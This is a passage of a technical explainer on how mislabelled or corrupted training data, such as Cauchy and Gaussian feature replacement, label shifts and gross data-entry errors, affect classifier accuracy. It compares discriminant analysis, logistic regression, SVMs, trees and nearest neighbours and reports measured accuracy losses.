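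This ability could be a disadvantage in a contamination test. A network trained on an image shifted by one pixel relative to its labels may learn to predict the neighboring pixel's label. On a clean test image, it would then shift the whole land-use map by one pixel and make errors along every border. Random swaps have no such pattern to learn, so a test that uses them could underestimate the damage a shift does to this kind of classifier.

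### Estimating the contamination rate from border pixels

Yan and colleagues propose two rough ways to estimate the share of wrong pixels in a real image, both based on counting the pixels near the boundary between classes.

One way to estimate the share of border pixels is to pick 100 to 200 pixels at random and count by eye how many lie on a boundary. Another is to label the whole image with a classifier trained on the contaminated data. A computer then examines the 3 × 3 square around each pixel and counts that pixel as a border pixel if at least two of the nine have a different label from the rest. Requiring two prevents a single misclassified pixel inside a field from turning its neighbors into border pixels. Both estimates assume that the true image and the misaligned one have about the same share of border pixels.

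In the field of 20 × 40 pixels, 116 pixels touch the edge, so both methods should estimate about 14.5%. With a sample of 150 pixels, the count by eye has a standard error of about 3 points. Neither method accounts for the size of the shift, so the estimate is correct only for a shift of two pixels in each direction. For a shift of one pixel, it is about twice the true share of 7.4%.

An analyst who knows the approximate shift can get a more accurate estimate by moving a copy of the label map by that distance and counting the pixels where the two maps differ. Those pixels would get the measurements of another class. In the example, this gives the correct count, 59 out of 800.

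In *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025) estimate the share of false links by adding artificial records to the files before linking them. An artificial record does not belong to any real person, so every link between it and a real record must be false. They use the number of these links to estimate how many links between real records are false.

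## What do Gaussian and Cauchy replacement imitate, and how do they act?

Gaussian and Cauchy replacement imitate gross errors by overwriting the features of some training observations with random numbers and leaving the labels unchanged. If the two classes are equally common, neither method changes the Bayes rule, however extreme the new numbers are. If one class is more common, the rule shifts toward it, but this usually raises the error rate only slightly. In the earlier example with classes of 90% and 10%, replacing 5% of the observations with Cauchy values raises the error rate by 0.05 percentage points, about a hundredth of the general limit of 5.26.

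### What gross errors look like

*Transcribing historical Canadian weather data* (Slonosky, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes errors found while digitizing nearly two million handwritten observations from 1768 to 1884. Transcribers misplaced decimal points (1.01 for 10.1), reversed digits (37 for 73) and misread a handwritten 51 as 57. The original observers also made mistakes, such as a barometer reading of 39.91 inches that should have been 29.91, judging by the readings around it.

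Wrong units are another common cause. *The growzen™ buddy smartphone app to improve adherence* reports that 40 of the 426 heights patients entered themselves were in meters instead of centimeters, making those values 100 times too small. Miscounting zeros in large numbers can cause similar errors. In *Opening the black box of article retractions*, a researcher whose paper was withdrawn blamed long strings of zeros, in which an extra or missing zero is hard to spot.

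Codes for missing values can also turn into gross errors. Slonosky and colleagues enter −999 when a reading is missing, and an analyst who overlooks the code will treat it as a temperature. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) calls such codes disguised missing values. It classifies outliers as signs of a possible error rather than as errors, since an extreme value can be correct.

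### How often audits find them

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled audits published between 1978 and 2008. On average, 6.57% of values were wrong when staff extracted them from medical records, 0.74% with optical scanning, 0.29% when one person typed them in and 0.14% when two people did so independently. Error rates in individual audits ranged from 0.02% to 27.84%, partly because different ways of counting errors can change the rate by a factor of two or more.

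Recent audits fall within the same range. *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977* reports errors in 1.6% of values after one round of transcription and 1.0% after a second. Slonosky and colleagues changed 2.4% of their entries during validation. The highest recent rate comes from a Melbourne hospital where nurses copied blood glucose readings onto paper charts while the meters also sent them to a computer. *Lost in Transcription* (Hazara, Barmanray and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,391 readings from 2019 and found that 13% had the wrong value on the chart and another 7.4% were missing.

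Many of these errors are small. In the Melbourne audit, 46% of the wrong values were off by less than 0.4 mmol/L, which the researchers considered too little to matter clinically. Impossible values are much rarer. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* found that only 0.09% of body mass index values in a Florida health system fell outside the range of 12 to 70. A range check misses wrong values that fall within the range, so it underestimates the total error rate.

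A few extreme values can still dominate a column's mean and standard deviation. *From fragmentation to federation* reports Ugandan patient records with an average weight of 132.8 kg and a standard deviation of 255.2 kg. Weights cannot be negative, so a spread this wide requires some very large entries. The clinic weighs patients only in kilograms, so the researchers blamed data entry rather than mixed units.

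### The Gaussian generator

For Gaussian replacement, Yan and colleagues calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the clean training set. The covariance matrix describes how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. They then replace the features of each selected observation with a random draw from the normal distribution N(μ, Σ).

The mean and variance are calculated from all classes together. In the two-bell example with equal classes, the mean is 0 and the variance is 2. The spread within each class contributes 1 to the variance, and the distance between the class means contributes the other 1. About 3.4% of the new values lie more than 3 units from zero, compared with 2.3% of the clean ones.

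Gaussian replacement therefore produces wrong values that mostly look ordinary, like 37 typed for 73. Feature swapping does too, and the two methods would be equivalent if the clean features, pooled across all classes, followed a normal distribution.

### The Cauchy generator

For Cauchy replacement, the new features are

X = Z/W, where Z ~ N(μ, Σ) and W = √Gamma(0.5, 2).

Z and W are independent. Σ is again the covariance matrix of the clean training set. Yan and colleagues draw a new μ for each run, uniformly between the smallest and largest values in the data, instead of using the training set's mean.

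A Gamma(0.5, 2) variable has the same distribution as the square of a standard normal variable, so W is the absolute value of a standard normal draw. The heavy tail comes from dividing Z by values of W close to zero. W is below 0.1 about 8% of the time, which multiplies Z by more than 10, and below 0.01 about 0.8% of the time, which multiplies Z by more than 100.

If μ is 0 and the variance is 1, the result is the standard Cauchy distribution. The probability of a value more than t units from zero is (2/π) × arctan(1/t). When t is large, making it ten times larger makes this probability only about ten times smaller.

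| Distance from the center | Chance of a larger distance, normal | Chance of a larger distance, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 scale unit | 31.7% | 50% |
| 3 scale units | 0.27% | 20.5% |
| 10 scale units | About 10⁻²³ | 6.3% |
| 100 scale units | Practically zero | 0.64% |

When 50 of 1,000 training observations are replaced with Cauchy values, the most extreme replacement typically lies about 46 units from the center, compared with about 2.5 units for standard normal values. The average of 1,000 Cauchy values varies as widely as a single one.

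When an observation has several features, the same W divides all of them, so a small W tends to produce extreme values in many features at once.

### Details that change a repeat of the test

The published formula divides both the center μ and the random part by W. The textbook version divides only the random part, then adds μ. *Robust Deep Mixture Models* (Wu and McLachlan, 2026) uses the textbook version for t distributions, which include the Cauchy.

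The two versions agree only when μ is 0. Otherwise, dividing μ by a small W pushes the observation away from zero, roughly in the direction of μ. For a feature with μ = 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the published formula puts about 23% of the values more than 10 units from zero, nearly all of them positive. The textbook version puts 7% that far out, on both sides of zero.

Anyone who repeats the test with standard software may get the textbook version without noticing, because it is the default in the mvtnorm package for the statistics language R. The package offers both versions, according to R Documentation's *The Multivariate t Distribution*. The default, "shifted", adds the center after the division, while "Kshirsagar" divides the center too.

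The 2 in Gamma(0.5, 2) could also be misread. Some authors, including Wu and McLachlan, give the gamma distribution's rate as the second number, but here the 2 has to be a scale, the inverse of a rate. Entering it as a rate halves W and puts every replaced value twice as far from zero.

Hofert (2013), in *On Sampling from the Multivariate t Distribution*, warns that the matrix Σ in these formulas is not the covariance of the data they generate. A Cauchy distribution has no covariance, so Σ only sets the scale.

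### Centers multiplied by 100

The versions that multiply the centers by 100 leave Σ the same, so the Gaussian recipe produces a tight cluster around the new center. The Cauchy recipe divides that center by W, which scatters the values much more widely.

A real decimal slip multiplies the individual value, so it preserves the value's relation to the label, which replacement destroys. Clean values between 1.5 and 3.5 become values between 150 and 350. In the two-bell example, multiplying a value by 100 does not change its sign, so the observation stays on the same side of the cut.

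The effect also depends on how far a feature's mean is from zero. If the mean is 0, multiplying it by 100 changes nothing. One of Yan and colleagues' artificial data sets combines two equally common normal classes with opposite means, so the true overall mean is 0. With 1,000 training observations, the measured mean is typically about 0.03 standard deviations from zero. Multiplying it by 100 moves the Gaussian center only about three standard deviations from zero, which is not an extremely large error.

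### The effect on the Bayes rule

Let g(x) be the density of the clean features and h(x) the density of the replacement features. Among the training observations at a point x, the replaced ones make up a share of

α(x) = εh(x) / ((1 − ε)g(x) + εh(x)).

The formula for feature swapping then applies with α(x) in place of ε. The probability p of class 1, whose prior is π, becomes

(1 − α(x))p + α(x)π.

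Under swapping, h equals g, so α(x) is ε everywhere. With Gaussian or Cauchy replacement, α(x) is small where clean observations are dense and can approach 1 where they are rare.

When the two classes are equally common, the Bayes rule stays the same, as it does under swapping.

When class 1 is the rarer class, the rule for the contaminated data predicts it only where

(1 − ε)g(x)(2p − 1) > εh(x)(1 − 2π).

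The left side is the lead of class 1 among the clean observations, and the right side is the lead of the common class among the replaced ones. If class 1 makes up 10% of the data, the 55.6% tipping point from feature swapping now applies to each point separately, so class 1 cannot win at any point where replaced observations exceed that share.

The table applies this to the two-bell means, with class 1 making up 10% of the data. The Gaussian replacement has a mean of −0.8 and a variance of 1.36, both calculated from the clean data. The Cauchy replacement uses the standard Cauchy distribution, centered at 0.

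| Replacement | Where the rule predicts the rare class | Recall of the rare class | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 1.10 | 46.1% | 0 points |
| Gaussian, 5% | Above 1.15 | 44.2% | 0.01 points |
| Gaussian, 10% | Above 1.20 | 42.2% | 0.04 points |
| Cauchy, 5% | From 1.18 to 3.76 | 42.7% | 0.05 points |
| Cauchy, 10% | From 1.26 to 3.39 | 38.7% | 0.18 points |

(The Gaussian rows also have an upper end, at about 12, but practically no clean observations lie beyond it.)

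The heavy tail of the Cauchy distribution gives the rare class an upper boundary at 3.76. A clean observation above this value almost certainly belongs to the rare class, but at 5% Cauchy contamination, most training observations there are replacements, and 90% of those have the common label. Although only 0.3% of the rare class lies above 3.76, this region accounts for more than half of the 0.05-point loss.

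No choice of h could raise the loss to 5.26 points. Replaced observations with the rare label cancel some of those with the common label, which lowers the general limit to (1 − 2π) × ε/(1 − ε), or 4.2 points here. The limit is lower still because replacement can only turn predictions of the rare class into predictions of the common class. A rule that always predicts the common class errs on 10% of the data instead of 7.0%, so the loss cannot exceed 3.0 points.

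More extreme replacements can do less harm to the Bayes rule. Multiplying the Gaussian center by 100 puts the replaced values around −80, where there are no clean observations, and the loss drops to zero. Such values can still harm a method that estimates means or distances from all the training data.

### Whole observations and single cells

Yan and colleagues replace all the features of a picked observation, whereas a misplaced decimal point usually spoils a single number. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise Outliers*, distinguish casewise contamination, in which an observation is either entirely clean or an outlier, from cellwise contamination, in which individual values go wrong. If each of d features is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the share of observations with at least one wrong value is

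1 − (1 − ε)^d.

With 5% wrong cells, this share is 51% for 14 features and 97% for 70.

Audits usually count wrong values, not wrong observations, so comparing them with contamination tests requires the same formula. At the 0.29% error rate that Garza and colleagues found for typing by one person, about 3% of records with ten values contain an error. At the 6.57% rate they found for extraction from medical records, about half do, if the errors are independent.

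Cellwise replacement leaves useful information in an observation's unreplaced cells, but it can change the Bayes rule even when the classes are equally common, which replacing whole observations cannot do. Suppose the two-bell example has two features, independent within each class, and an observation has the values −1.5 and 4. In clean data, these values together favor the second class by 148 to 1. If 5% of the cells in each column are replaced with standard Cauchy values, the 4 favors the second class by only 5.5 to 1, because a value so unusual in clean data could easily be a replacement. The −1.5 favors the first class by about 16 to 1, so the best decision becomes the first class. Few clean observations combine such values, so the accuracy loss is small.

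Wrong cells can be hard to find. In a table of 297 cars that Hubert and colleagues discuss, one car is listed as accelerating to 60 miles per hour in 0 seconds, an obvious error. Another has a recorded width that is normal for cars in general but too small for a car with its top speed and acceleration. To catch such cases, one method they describe predicts each value from the other features in the row and flags recorded values that differ greatly from the prediction.

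Many robust methods discard or downweight whole observations, and they need at least half of the observations to be completely clean. With many features, a small share of wrong cells is enough to violate this condition. Hubert and colleagues also show that if an estimate of the data's center always rotates along with the data, it can tolerate wrong values in only about 1/d of each column, where d is the number of features. With ten features, that is 10%. Newer versions of discriminant analysis therefore use estimates designed to handle wrong cells, and one from 2026 also handles them in the new observations it classifies.

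Current software for simulating errors often works cell by cell. The tool in *CURED* (2026) can, for example, multiply a value by 10 to imitate a wrong unit, and the error rate is defined as the share of cells that are wrong. Users can place errors completely at random, or make their location depend on another column or on the value itself. Yan and colleagues' recipes match the completely random option, but they apply it to whole observations.

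The same contamination rate usually affects more rows when it applies to cells than when it applies to whole observations. In a table with ten columns, corrupting 10% of the cells at random affects about 65% of the rows, while replacing 10% of the observations affects 10% of them. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) reports tests of error detection that use cell rates, with 10%, 20% and 30% of cells corrupted by typing errors, missing values, swaps or Gaussian noise.

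## Why do extreme values ruin some classifiers and leave others unharmed?

Extreme values ruin classifiers that rely on averages or squared distances, because one value can outweigh all the others. They do little harm to classifiers that use only the order of the values, or only the training observations close to the one they are classifying. Cauchy replacement hardly changes the best possible rule, yet some methods can end up far from it even with unlimited data.

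### What one far-away value does to an average

Suppose the two-bell training set has 500 observations in each class, and a typing error turns one value in the first class into 500. The mean of that class rises by 500/500 = 1, from −1 to about 0. The common variance, which averages squared distances, rises from 1 to about 250. The class median moves by less than 0.01.

Linear discriminant analysis puts its cut halfway between the two class means, so the cut moves from 0 to 0.5 and the error rises by 2.9 points. With more features, the inflated variance also raises the error. With two equally informative features that are independent within each class, the lowest possible error is 7.9%. Discriminant analysis gives less weight to features with a large variance, so after the same typing error in one of them, it gives that feature almost no weight. Its error doubles to 15.9%, although 999 of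 the 1,000 values in that column are correct.

An observation has high leverage if its features are far from those of the other observations. The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can make it completely unreliable. A single bad observation can do this to a mean, but it takes half of the data to do it to a median.

### Discriminant analysis with Cauchy values

Now replace 5% of the two-bell training set with standard Cauchy values and keep the labels. The average of any number of standard Cauchy values is again a standard Cauchy value, so these observations do not average out. If C₁ and C₂ are the averages of the replaced values in the two classes, the estimated class means are

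−0.95 + 0.05 C₁ and 0.95 + 0.05 C₂.

The cut lies halfway between them, at 0.05 × (C₁ + C₂)/2. The average of C₁ and C₂ is also standard Cauchy, so the cut moves by 0.05 times a standard Cauchy value, however large the training set is.

In half of all runs, the cut moves by less than 0.05 and accuracy falls by less than 0.03 percentage points. The cut moves by more than 1 if the Cauchy value exceeds 20 in absolute value, which has a probability of (2/π) × arctan(1/20) = 3.2%, and accuracy then falls by at least 10 percentage points.

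The estimated means can also end up in reverse order. This happens if C₁ exceeds C₂ by more than 38, which has a probability of (1/π) × arctan(1/19) ≈ 1.7%. The classifier then assigns high values to the class with low values, and its error is above 50%.

These rare failures account for most of the mean loss, which over many runs is about 1.5 points, or about fifty times the median. An average over 100 runs, the number Yan and colleagues used, typically includes about three failures but could easily include one or six. Anyone who tests discriminant analysis with Cauchy values should therefore report the median loss as well.

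This calculation assumes exactly equal class sizes. When the sizes differ, the estimated variance also affects the cut. With 100,000 observations, the estimated variance is typically about 350 instead of 1, so a chance imbalance of 50,150 to 49,850 moves the cut by another 1.1. As the sample grows, the variance grows faster than the imbalance shrinks, so more data makes the classifier worse.

Multiplying the centers by 100 does more predictable damage. In the earlier example with classes of 90% and 10%, 5% Gaussian replacement with the multiplied centers does not change the Bayes rule, but it raises discriminant analysis's variance estimate to about 299 and moves the cut from 1.10 to about 342. The classifier then never predicts the rare class, and its accuracy falls by 3.0 points.

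One fix is to put the cut halfway between the class medians. In a large sample from the two-bell example, 5% Cauchy replacement moves the medians from −1 and +1 to −0.97 and +0.97, so the cut stays at 0.

### Linear boundaries and bad leverage points

Logistic regression also has a linear boundary but finds it differently. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results, converts the sum into a probability, and penalizes training observations whose recorded label gets a low probability. An extreme value with the right label is harmless because the model already predicts that label with near certainty, so the penalty is close to zero. An extreme value with the wrong label gets a penalty that grows in proportion to its distance from the boundary. The model can reduce this penalty by shrinking its coefficients.

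*The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proves that, contrary to earlier claims, adding outliers cannot make logistic regression coefficients grow without limit. Outliers can, however, push the coefficients arbitrarily close to zero, and two per feature are enough. The proof places two observations with opposite labels far out along each axis. Any model with sizeable coefficients then misclassifies at least one of these points with high confidence, and the penalty for that one mistake exceeds the total penalty of a model that ignores the features.

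Croux and colleagues call far-away observations with the wrong label bad leverage points. To show their effect, they added one observation to a classic data set of 39, which relates the narrowing of blood vessels in the skin to the volume and rate of breathing, and moved it along a line through the two features. The coefficients stayed near 5.2 and 4.6 when the added observation lay far out on the side that matched its label, but shrank toward zero when it lay far out on the other side. In the second case, the share of correct classifications fell to nearly 50%. An analyst may miss this failure because the standard errors do not become very large, as they would if the coefficients grew without limit.

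Contamination tests replace observations instead of adding them. Replacement can also make the coefficients grow without limit if it removes all the observations in the region where the classes overlap. Random replacement at 5% is very unlikely to do this.

In the two-bell example, about half of the extreme Cauchy values have the wrong label. With equal class sizes, the coefficient in logistic regression always has the same sign as the difference between the two estimated means, because the total penalty is convex and, starting from a coefficient of zero, falls only in that direction. Logistic regression therefore reverses the classes in the same 1.7% of runs as discriminant analysis. The same argument applies to the linear support vector machine, whose penalty is also convex. But logistic regression and the support vector machine usually avoid the other large losses of discriminant analysis,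 which come from extreme values with the right label.

Small coefficients can also cause errors in feature selection. The lasso is a penalty that sets the coefficients of weakly related features to exactly zero. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) shows that 5 or 10 outliers visibly shrink the coefficient of a relevant feature. When the data also contain 999 irrelevant features, the lasso may then miss the relevant one.

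Croux and colleagues propose dropping high-leverage observations before fitting the model. They compute the center and covariance matrix from the most tightly clustered 75% of the observations, measure every observation's distance from that center, and give zero weight to those beyond a cutoff. In 1,000 simulated samples of 100 observations each, adding 11 bad leverage points made ordinary logistic regression classify fewer of the original observations correctly. The weighted version classified as many correctly as before the points were added, and was only slightly less precise on clean data. It also discards correctly labeled extreme values, but these have almost no effect on the fit.

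### Gaussian kernels, neighbors and trees

A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel scores a new observation by its similarity to the training observations. The similarity between two observations a distance d apart is e^(−γd²), where γ sets how fast similarity declines with distance. With γ = ½, the similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.01 at a distance of 3, and about 10⁻²² at a distance of 10. Training also caps the weight of each observation. A false observation at 500 can therefore influence predictions around 500, where there are no clean observations, but not predictions around 0.

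Hampel's influence function measures how fast a result changes when one adds a tiny share of data at a chosen point. If the function is bounded, no single point can have an unlimited effect, however extreme it is. Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, give conditions for such bounds and treat support vector machines, kernel logistic regression and the AdaBoost penalty as special cases.

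*Consistency and Robustness Properties of Support Vector Machines for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Van Messem and Christmann, 2010) lists two main requirements for a robust support vector machine. The kernel must be bounded, like the Gaussian kernel, whose values never exceed 1, and the penalty must grow at most linearly with the error. A linear kernel fails the first requirement because it multiplies feature values, and a squared penalty fails the second.

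In their formula, the bound also depends on regularization, the part of the training objective that favors smooth rules. The maximum influence is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the regularization strength. Consistency requires λ to approach zero as the training set grows, so the guaranteed limit on the influence of a given share of bad data becomes weaker. However, far-away values do not necessarily gain influence on predictions for clean data, because their similarity to clean observations is still close to zero.

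Extreme values don't affect a nearest-neighbor vote because any clean test observation has many clean training observations closer to it than a false one at 500. Cannings and colleagues note that the k-nearest-neighbor classifier is consistent for any distribution of the data, including heavy-tailed ones. Replaced values that land among the clean data still count in the vote, and they act like swapped features.

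A decision tree splits observations by tests such as "is x above 0.2?" Values of 10 and 10,000 both pass this test, so only the order of the values matters. A tree that keeps splitting until it fits every observation may put an extreme value in its own branch, but few clean test observations reach that branch. Random forests and boosted trees are protected in the same way because they combine decision trees.

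### Do support vector machines need bounded features?

The limit of ε/(1 − ε) depends on the consistency of support vector machines, for which Yan and colleagues cite a proof by Ingo Steinwart. In *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers* (2005), Steinwart assumes that the features lie in a compact space, such as a closed and bounded region, and Cannings and colleagues state the same condition. Cauchy and normal values both violate it because neither distribution has a largest possible value, so the proof, taken literally, does not cover even clean two-bell data.

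Later work removes the condition. Van Messem and Christmann present a theorem that holds for every distribution on a closed set of feature values, which can be the whole real line. The theorem requires a convex penalty of limited steepness, a bounded kernel, and a λ that approaches zero slowly enough for λ²n to grow without limit, where n is the number of training observations. Dumpert (2017), in *Universal Consistency and Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines*, relies on the same result for even more general feature spaces and traces it to a 2009 article by Christmann, Van Messem and Steinwart.

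*On consistency and robustness properties of Support Vector Machines for heavy-tailed distributions* adds that the kernel's functions must be able to approximate any target, a property called density. The Gaussian kernel has this property on unbounded data too, so the limit of ε/(1 − ε) still holds for these machines under Cauchy replacement.

Replacing every feature value x with arctan(x) leads to the same conclusion without the newer theorem. This transformation maps the real line into the range from −π/2 to π/2. No two different values become equal, so the lowest possible error does not change, and Steinwart's original proof applies to the transformed data.

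### How scaling spreads the damage

Analysts usually put all features on a common scale before training a support vector machine or a nearest-neighbor classifier. If they compute the scale from contaminated data, extreme values can harm a classifier they would not otherwise affect.

Standardizing subtracts the column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In the clean two-bell data, the whole column has a variance of 2. After Cauchy replacement at rate ε, the median of the sample variance is about

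2(1 − ε) + 1.4ε²n.

The second term grows with n because a larger sample contains more extreme values. Min–max scaling, which maps the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1, is even more sensitive to them. The table shows the distance between the two class means after each kind of scaling, with 5% Cauchy replacement.

| Training observations | Typical standard deviation | Gap after standardizing | Gap after min–max scaling | Gap after scaling by quartiles |
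|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, clean | 1.4 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.33 | 0.003 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 18.8 | 0.11 | 0.0003 | 0.95 |

On standardized clean data, a Gaussian kernel with γ = ½ gives two observations at the opposite class means a similarity of 0.37. With 100,000 contaminated observations, this similarity rises to 0.99, so the machine can hardly separate the classes unless the analyst chooses a much larger γ. A linear method needs a coefficient about 13 times as large to draw an equally sharp boundary. Many linear methods penalize squared coefficients, which makes the penalty for this boundary about 176 times as large.

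Nearest-neighbor methods are harmed most when the extreme values are concentrated in one column. Suppose a table of 1,000 rows has one informative feature and one irrelevant feature, and ten of the informative values are the missing-value code −999. The standard deviation of that column rises to about 100. After standardization, a difference of 1 in the irrelevant feature counts as much as a difference of about 100 in the informative one, whose clean values span only about 8. The irrelevant feature then largely determines which observations are the nearest neighbors.

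The remedy is to subtract the median and divide by the distance between the quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. This distance is 2.10 in the two-bell data, both clean and with 5% Cauchy replacement. Even if all the replaced values were infinitely far to the right, it would rise only to 2.22. The method fails if more than a quarter of the column is extreme on one side, or if the distance is zero, which can happen when at least half of the values are identical.

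Scaling by quartiles preserves the clean data's scale but leaves the extreme values in the column. It therefore protects Gaussian kernels and nearest neighbors, but discriminant analysis fails exactly as it does without scaling, because its predictions don't depend on the scale. For that method, the analyst has to limit the extreme values or use robust estimates of the means and covariance matrix. Decision trees need neither step, and Hu and Ghelichi list trees' robustness to feature scaling as one reason they are popular in industry.

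### Heavy tails in high dimensions

Extreme values can be correct measurements from classes with heavy tails. Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023), in *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, calculated the error of linear classifiers on such classes. They let the numbers of observations and features grow together in a fixed ratio. Each observation is its class center plus normal noise with a random variance. Depending on how this variance is distributed, the features can be nearly normal or as heavy-tailed as the Cauchy distribution. Their formulas agreed closely with simulations with 1,000 features.

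Mixing infinite-variance noise into normal classes raised the test error for both the squared and the logistic penalty. The test data had the same heavy tails as the training data, so some of the additional errors come from test observations that are hard for any classifier. The increase is therefore not the accuracy loss that a contamination test measures.

When the variance was held constant, however, heavy tails lowered the error. A few distant observations account for much of the variance, so the others are closer to their class center. For one of the distributions studied, the average distance from the center is 89% of that for normal data with the same variance. Whether heavy tails help or hurt depends on what is held fixed in the comparison. Cauchy replacement doesn't provide this benefit because it leaves 95% of the data unchanged and adds extreme values with uninformative labels.

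Heavy tails also change how much regularization is best. For two normal classes of equal size, earlier work found that the strongest possible regularization gives the lowest error. Adomaityte and colleagues found that a limited amount works best for heavy-tailed classes, and that this amount depends on the number of observations per feature. The strongest regularization probably does worse there because it reduces a linear classifier to comparing class averages, which are unreliable when the tails are heavy.

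### Outlier tests of current methods

TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, was very robust to outliers in one test, unlike an ordinary neural network, even though tabular foundation models also standardize their inputs. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, the main paper on TabPFN, describes the test, which gives each cell of the table a 2% chance of being multiplied by a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum.

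In a table with ten columns, this procedure affects about 18% of the rows, but it is milder than Cauchy replacement. A multiplied value keeps its sign and therefore some of its relation to the label. The maximum multiplier also keeps the standard deviation from growing with the size of the table. With a maximum of 100, for example, the standard deviation of a column centered on zero would be about eight times as large as in the clean table, however many rows there were.

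*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees, on 49 data sets. On clean data, TabPFN scored 0.854 on average and XGBoost scored 0.828. In a condition labeled "mono_cube", they scored 0.848 and 0.828. If the label means that the researchers cubed the feature values, a value of 10 became 1,000 but the order of the values stayed the same, so a tree method should be unaffected. Replacing values with their ranks in both training and test data should not affect trees either, but XGBoost's score fell to 0.737 in the condition "mono_rank", so that condition must have involved more than a change of scale.

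Another approach is to change the penalty. A broad learning system is a wide, shallow neural network with random internal connections, which trains only its output weights, usually by minimizing squared errors. A squared penalty punishes an extreme observation even if the prediction is on the correct side, because a score of 8 is far from a target of 1. Akhtar, Rahaman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Broad Learning System with Wave Loss for Classification under Data Uncertainty*, replace it with the wave loss. In its symmetric form, with its upper limit set to 1, the penalty for an error of size u is

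u²/(1 + u²).

The wave loss gives an error of 1 a penalty of 0.5 and an error of 10 a penalty of 0.99, compared with 1 and 100 under the squared penalty. Training adjusts the weights according to how steeply the penalty rises, and the wave loss is almost flat at an error of 10, so extreme errors have almost no effect on the result. However, the wave loss is not convex, so training may settle on a solution that is not the best one.

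On 30 standard data sets, the wave loss raised average accuracy from 82.1% to 86.7%. When Akhtar and colleagues injected noise and outliers, accuracy fell substantially more slowly with the wave loss than with the squared penalty. The 4.6-point gain on the standard data sets does not by itself measure robustness, because the new method also searches for the weights differently.

*When Data Quality Issues Collide* (2025) found that outliers mattered less than other data faults in models that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. The influence score of outliers ranged across the models from 6.05% for decision trees to 12.14% for naive Bayes. Class imbalance, overlap between the classes and noisy feature values all scored higher. The difference between these two methods fits how they work, since a tree uses only the order of the values, while the usual form of naive Bayes estimates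 a mean and a variance for every feature in every class.

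## How much accuracy have experiments measured as lost?

In experiments with published numbers, corrupting 5% of the training data usually lowers accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, while the theoretical limit is 5.26. The loss depends on the classifier, the amount of training data, and details of the test that researchers often don't report.

### Support vector machines on 13 data sets

Yan and colleagues tested support vector machines on three artificial data sets and on ten from the UC Irvine repository, a public collection that researchers use to compare classifiers. One artificial set has two normally distributed classes with ten features, and a flat boundary separates them best. The other two have winding boundaries. The real sets range in size from 214 glass samples to 19,020 telescope recordings.

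For most sets, they trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. For the two largest, they trained on 20% and 10% (1,320 and 1,902 observations). They averaged the losses over the 100 contaminations at each rate, then repeated the procedure and averaged again. All the machines used a Gaussian kernel except the one for image segmentation, which used a polynomial kernel of degree 3. A polynomial kernel of fixed degree limits how complicated the boundary can be, so that machine is not universally consistent and the theorem does not cover it.

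Yan and colleagues report the losses on these 13 data sets only as plotted curves. They show six of the ten real sets and say that the others look similar. Anyone who wants exact losses for each recipe has to repeat the experiments, but the paper's description of them is incomplete and sometimes inconsistent. For the mixture of two normal classes, the paper gives the training part as 80% of the data in one place and as 1,000 observations, with 2,000 for testing, in another. Yan and colleagues also generated that mixture's covariance matrix from random numbers and did not print it, so a repeat could produce a much easier or harder problem.

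### The cropland image

Yan and colleagues give numbers for the cropland image. They built it from typical yearly greenness curves for five land uses, added a little noise to every pixel, rotated it by 10 degrees and resampled it with a random offset for each of the ten dates. They give the standard deviation of this offset as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another. The resulting image has 247 × 233 = 57,551 pixels.

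They then made two mis-registered versions of the image and divided the data into five parts. They trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, always using the original image for the test.

| Training image | Average accuracy | Accuracy loss | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.02% | | |
| About 3% of the data contaminated | 98.01% | 0.01 points | 3.1 points |
| About 4% of the data contaminated | 97.99% | 0.03 points | 4.2 points |

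These losses are too small to distinguish from zero. With the original image, accuracy varied from 97.90% to 98.14% across the five parts. In one part, training on either mis-registered image gave slightly better results than training on the original.

The classes hardly overlap, which explains the small loss from 4% wrong pixels better than field size does. Wrong labels therefore rarely outnumber right ones anywhere in the feature space, and errors between neighboring fields also partly cancel. Yan and colleagues attribute the small loss to the fields being much larger than a pixel, but field size mainly determines how many pixels a shift puts in the wrong class, and the contamination rate already accounts for that.

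### AdaBoost with 5% of the labels flipped

Yan and colleagues took their AdaBoost results from earlier papers. The earlier experimenters trained AdaBoost on 90% of each data set, once with the original labels and once with 5% of the labels flipped at random to another class.

| Data set | Error, original labels | Error, 5% flipped | Accuracy loss | Relative increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
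| Glass | 22.00% | 22.35% | 0.35 points | 2% |
| Ecoli | 14.80% | 15.91% | 1.11 points | 8% |
| Breast cancer | 3.20% | 4.58% | 1.38 points | 43% |
| Ionosphere | 6.40% | 8.17% | 1.77 points | 28% |
| Diabetes | 26.60% | 28.41% | 1.81 points | 7% |
| Soybean | 7.57% | 9.61% | 2.04 points | 27% |
| Votes | 4.80% | 7.14% | 2.34 points | 49% |
| Sonar | 15.60% | 17.96% | 2.36 points | 15% |
| Liver | 30.70% | 33.86% | 3.16 points | 10% |

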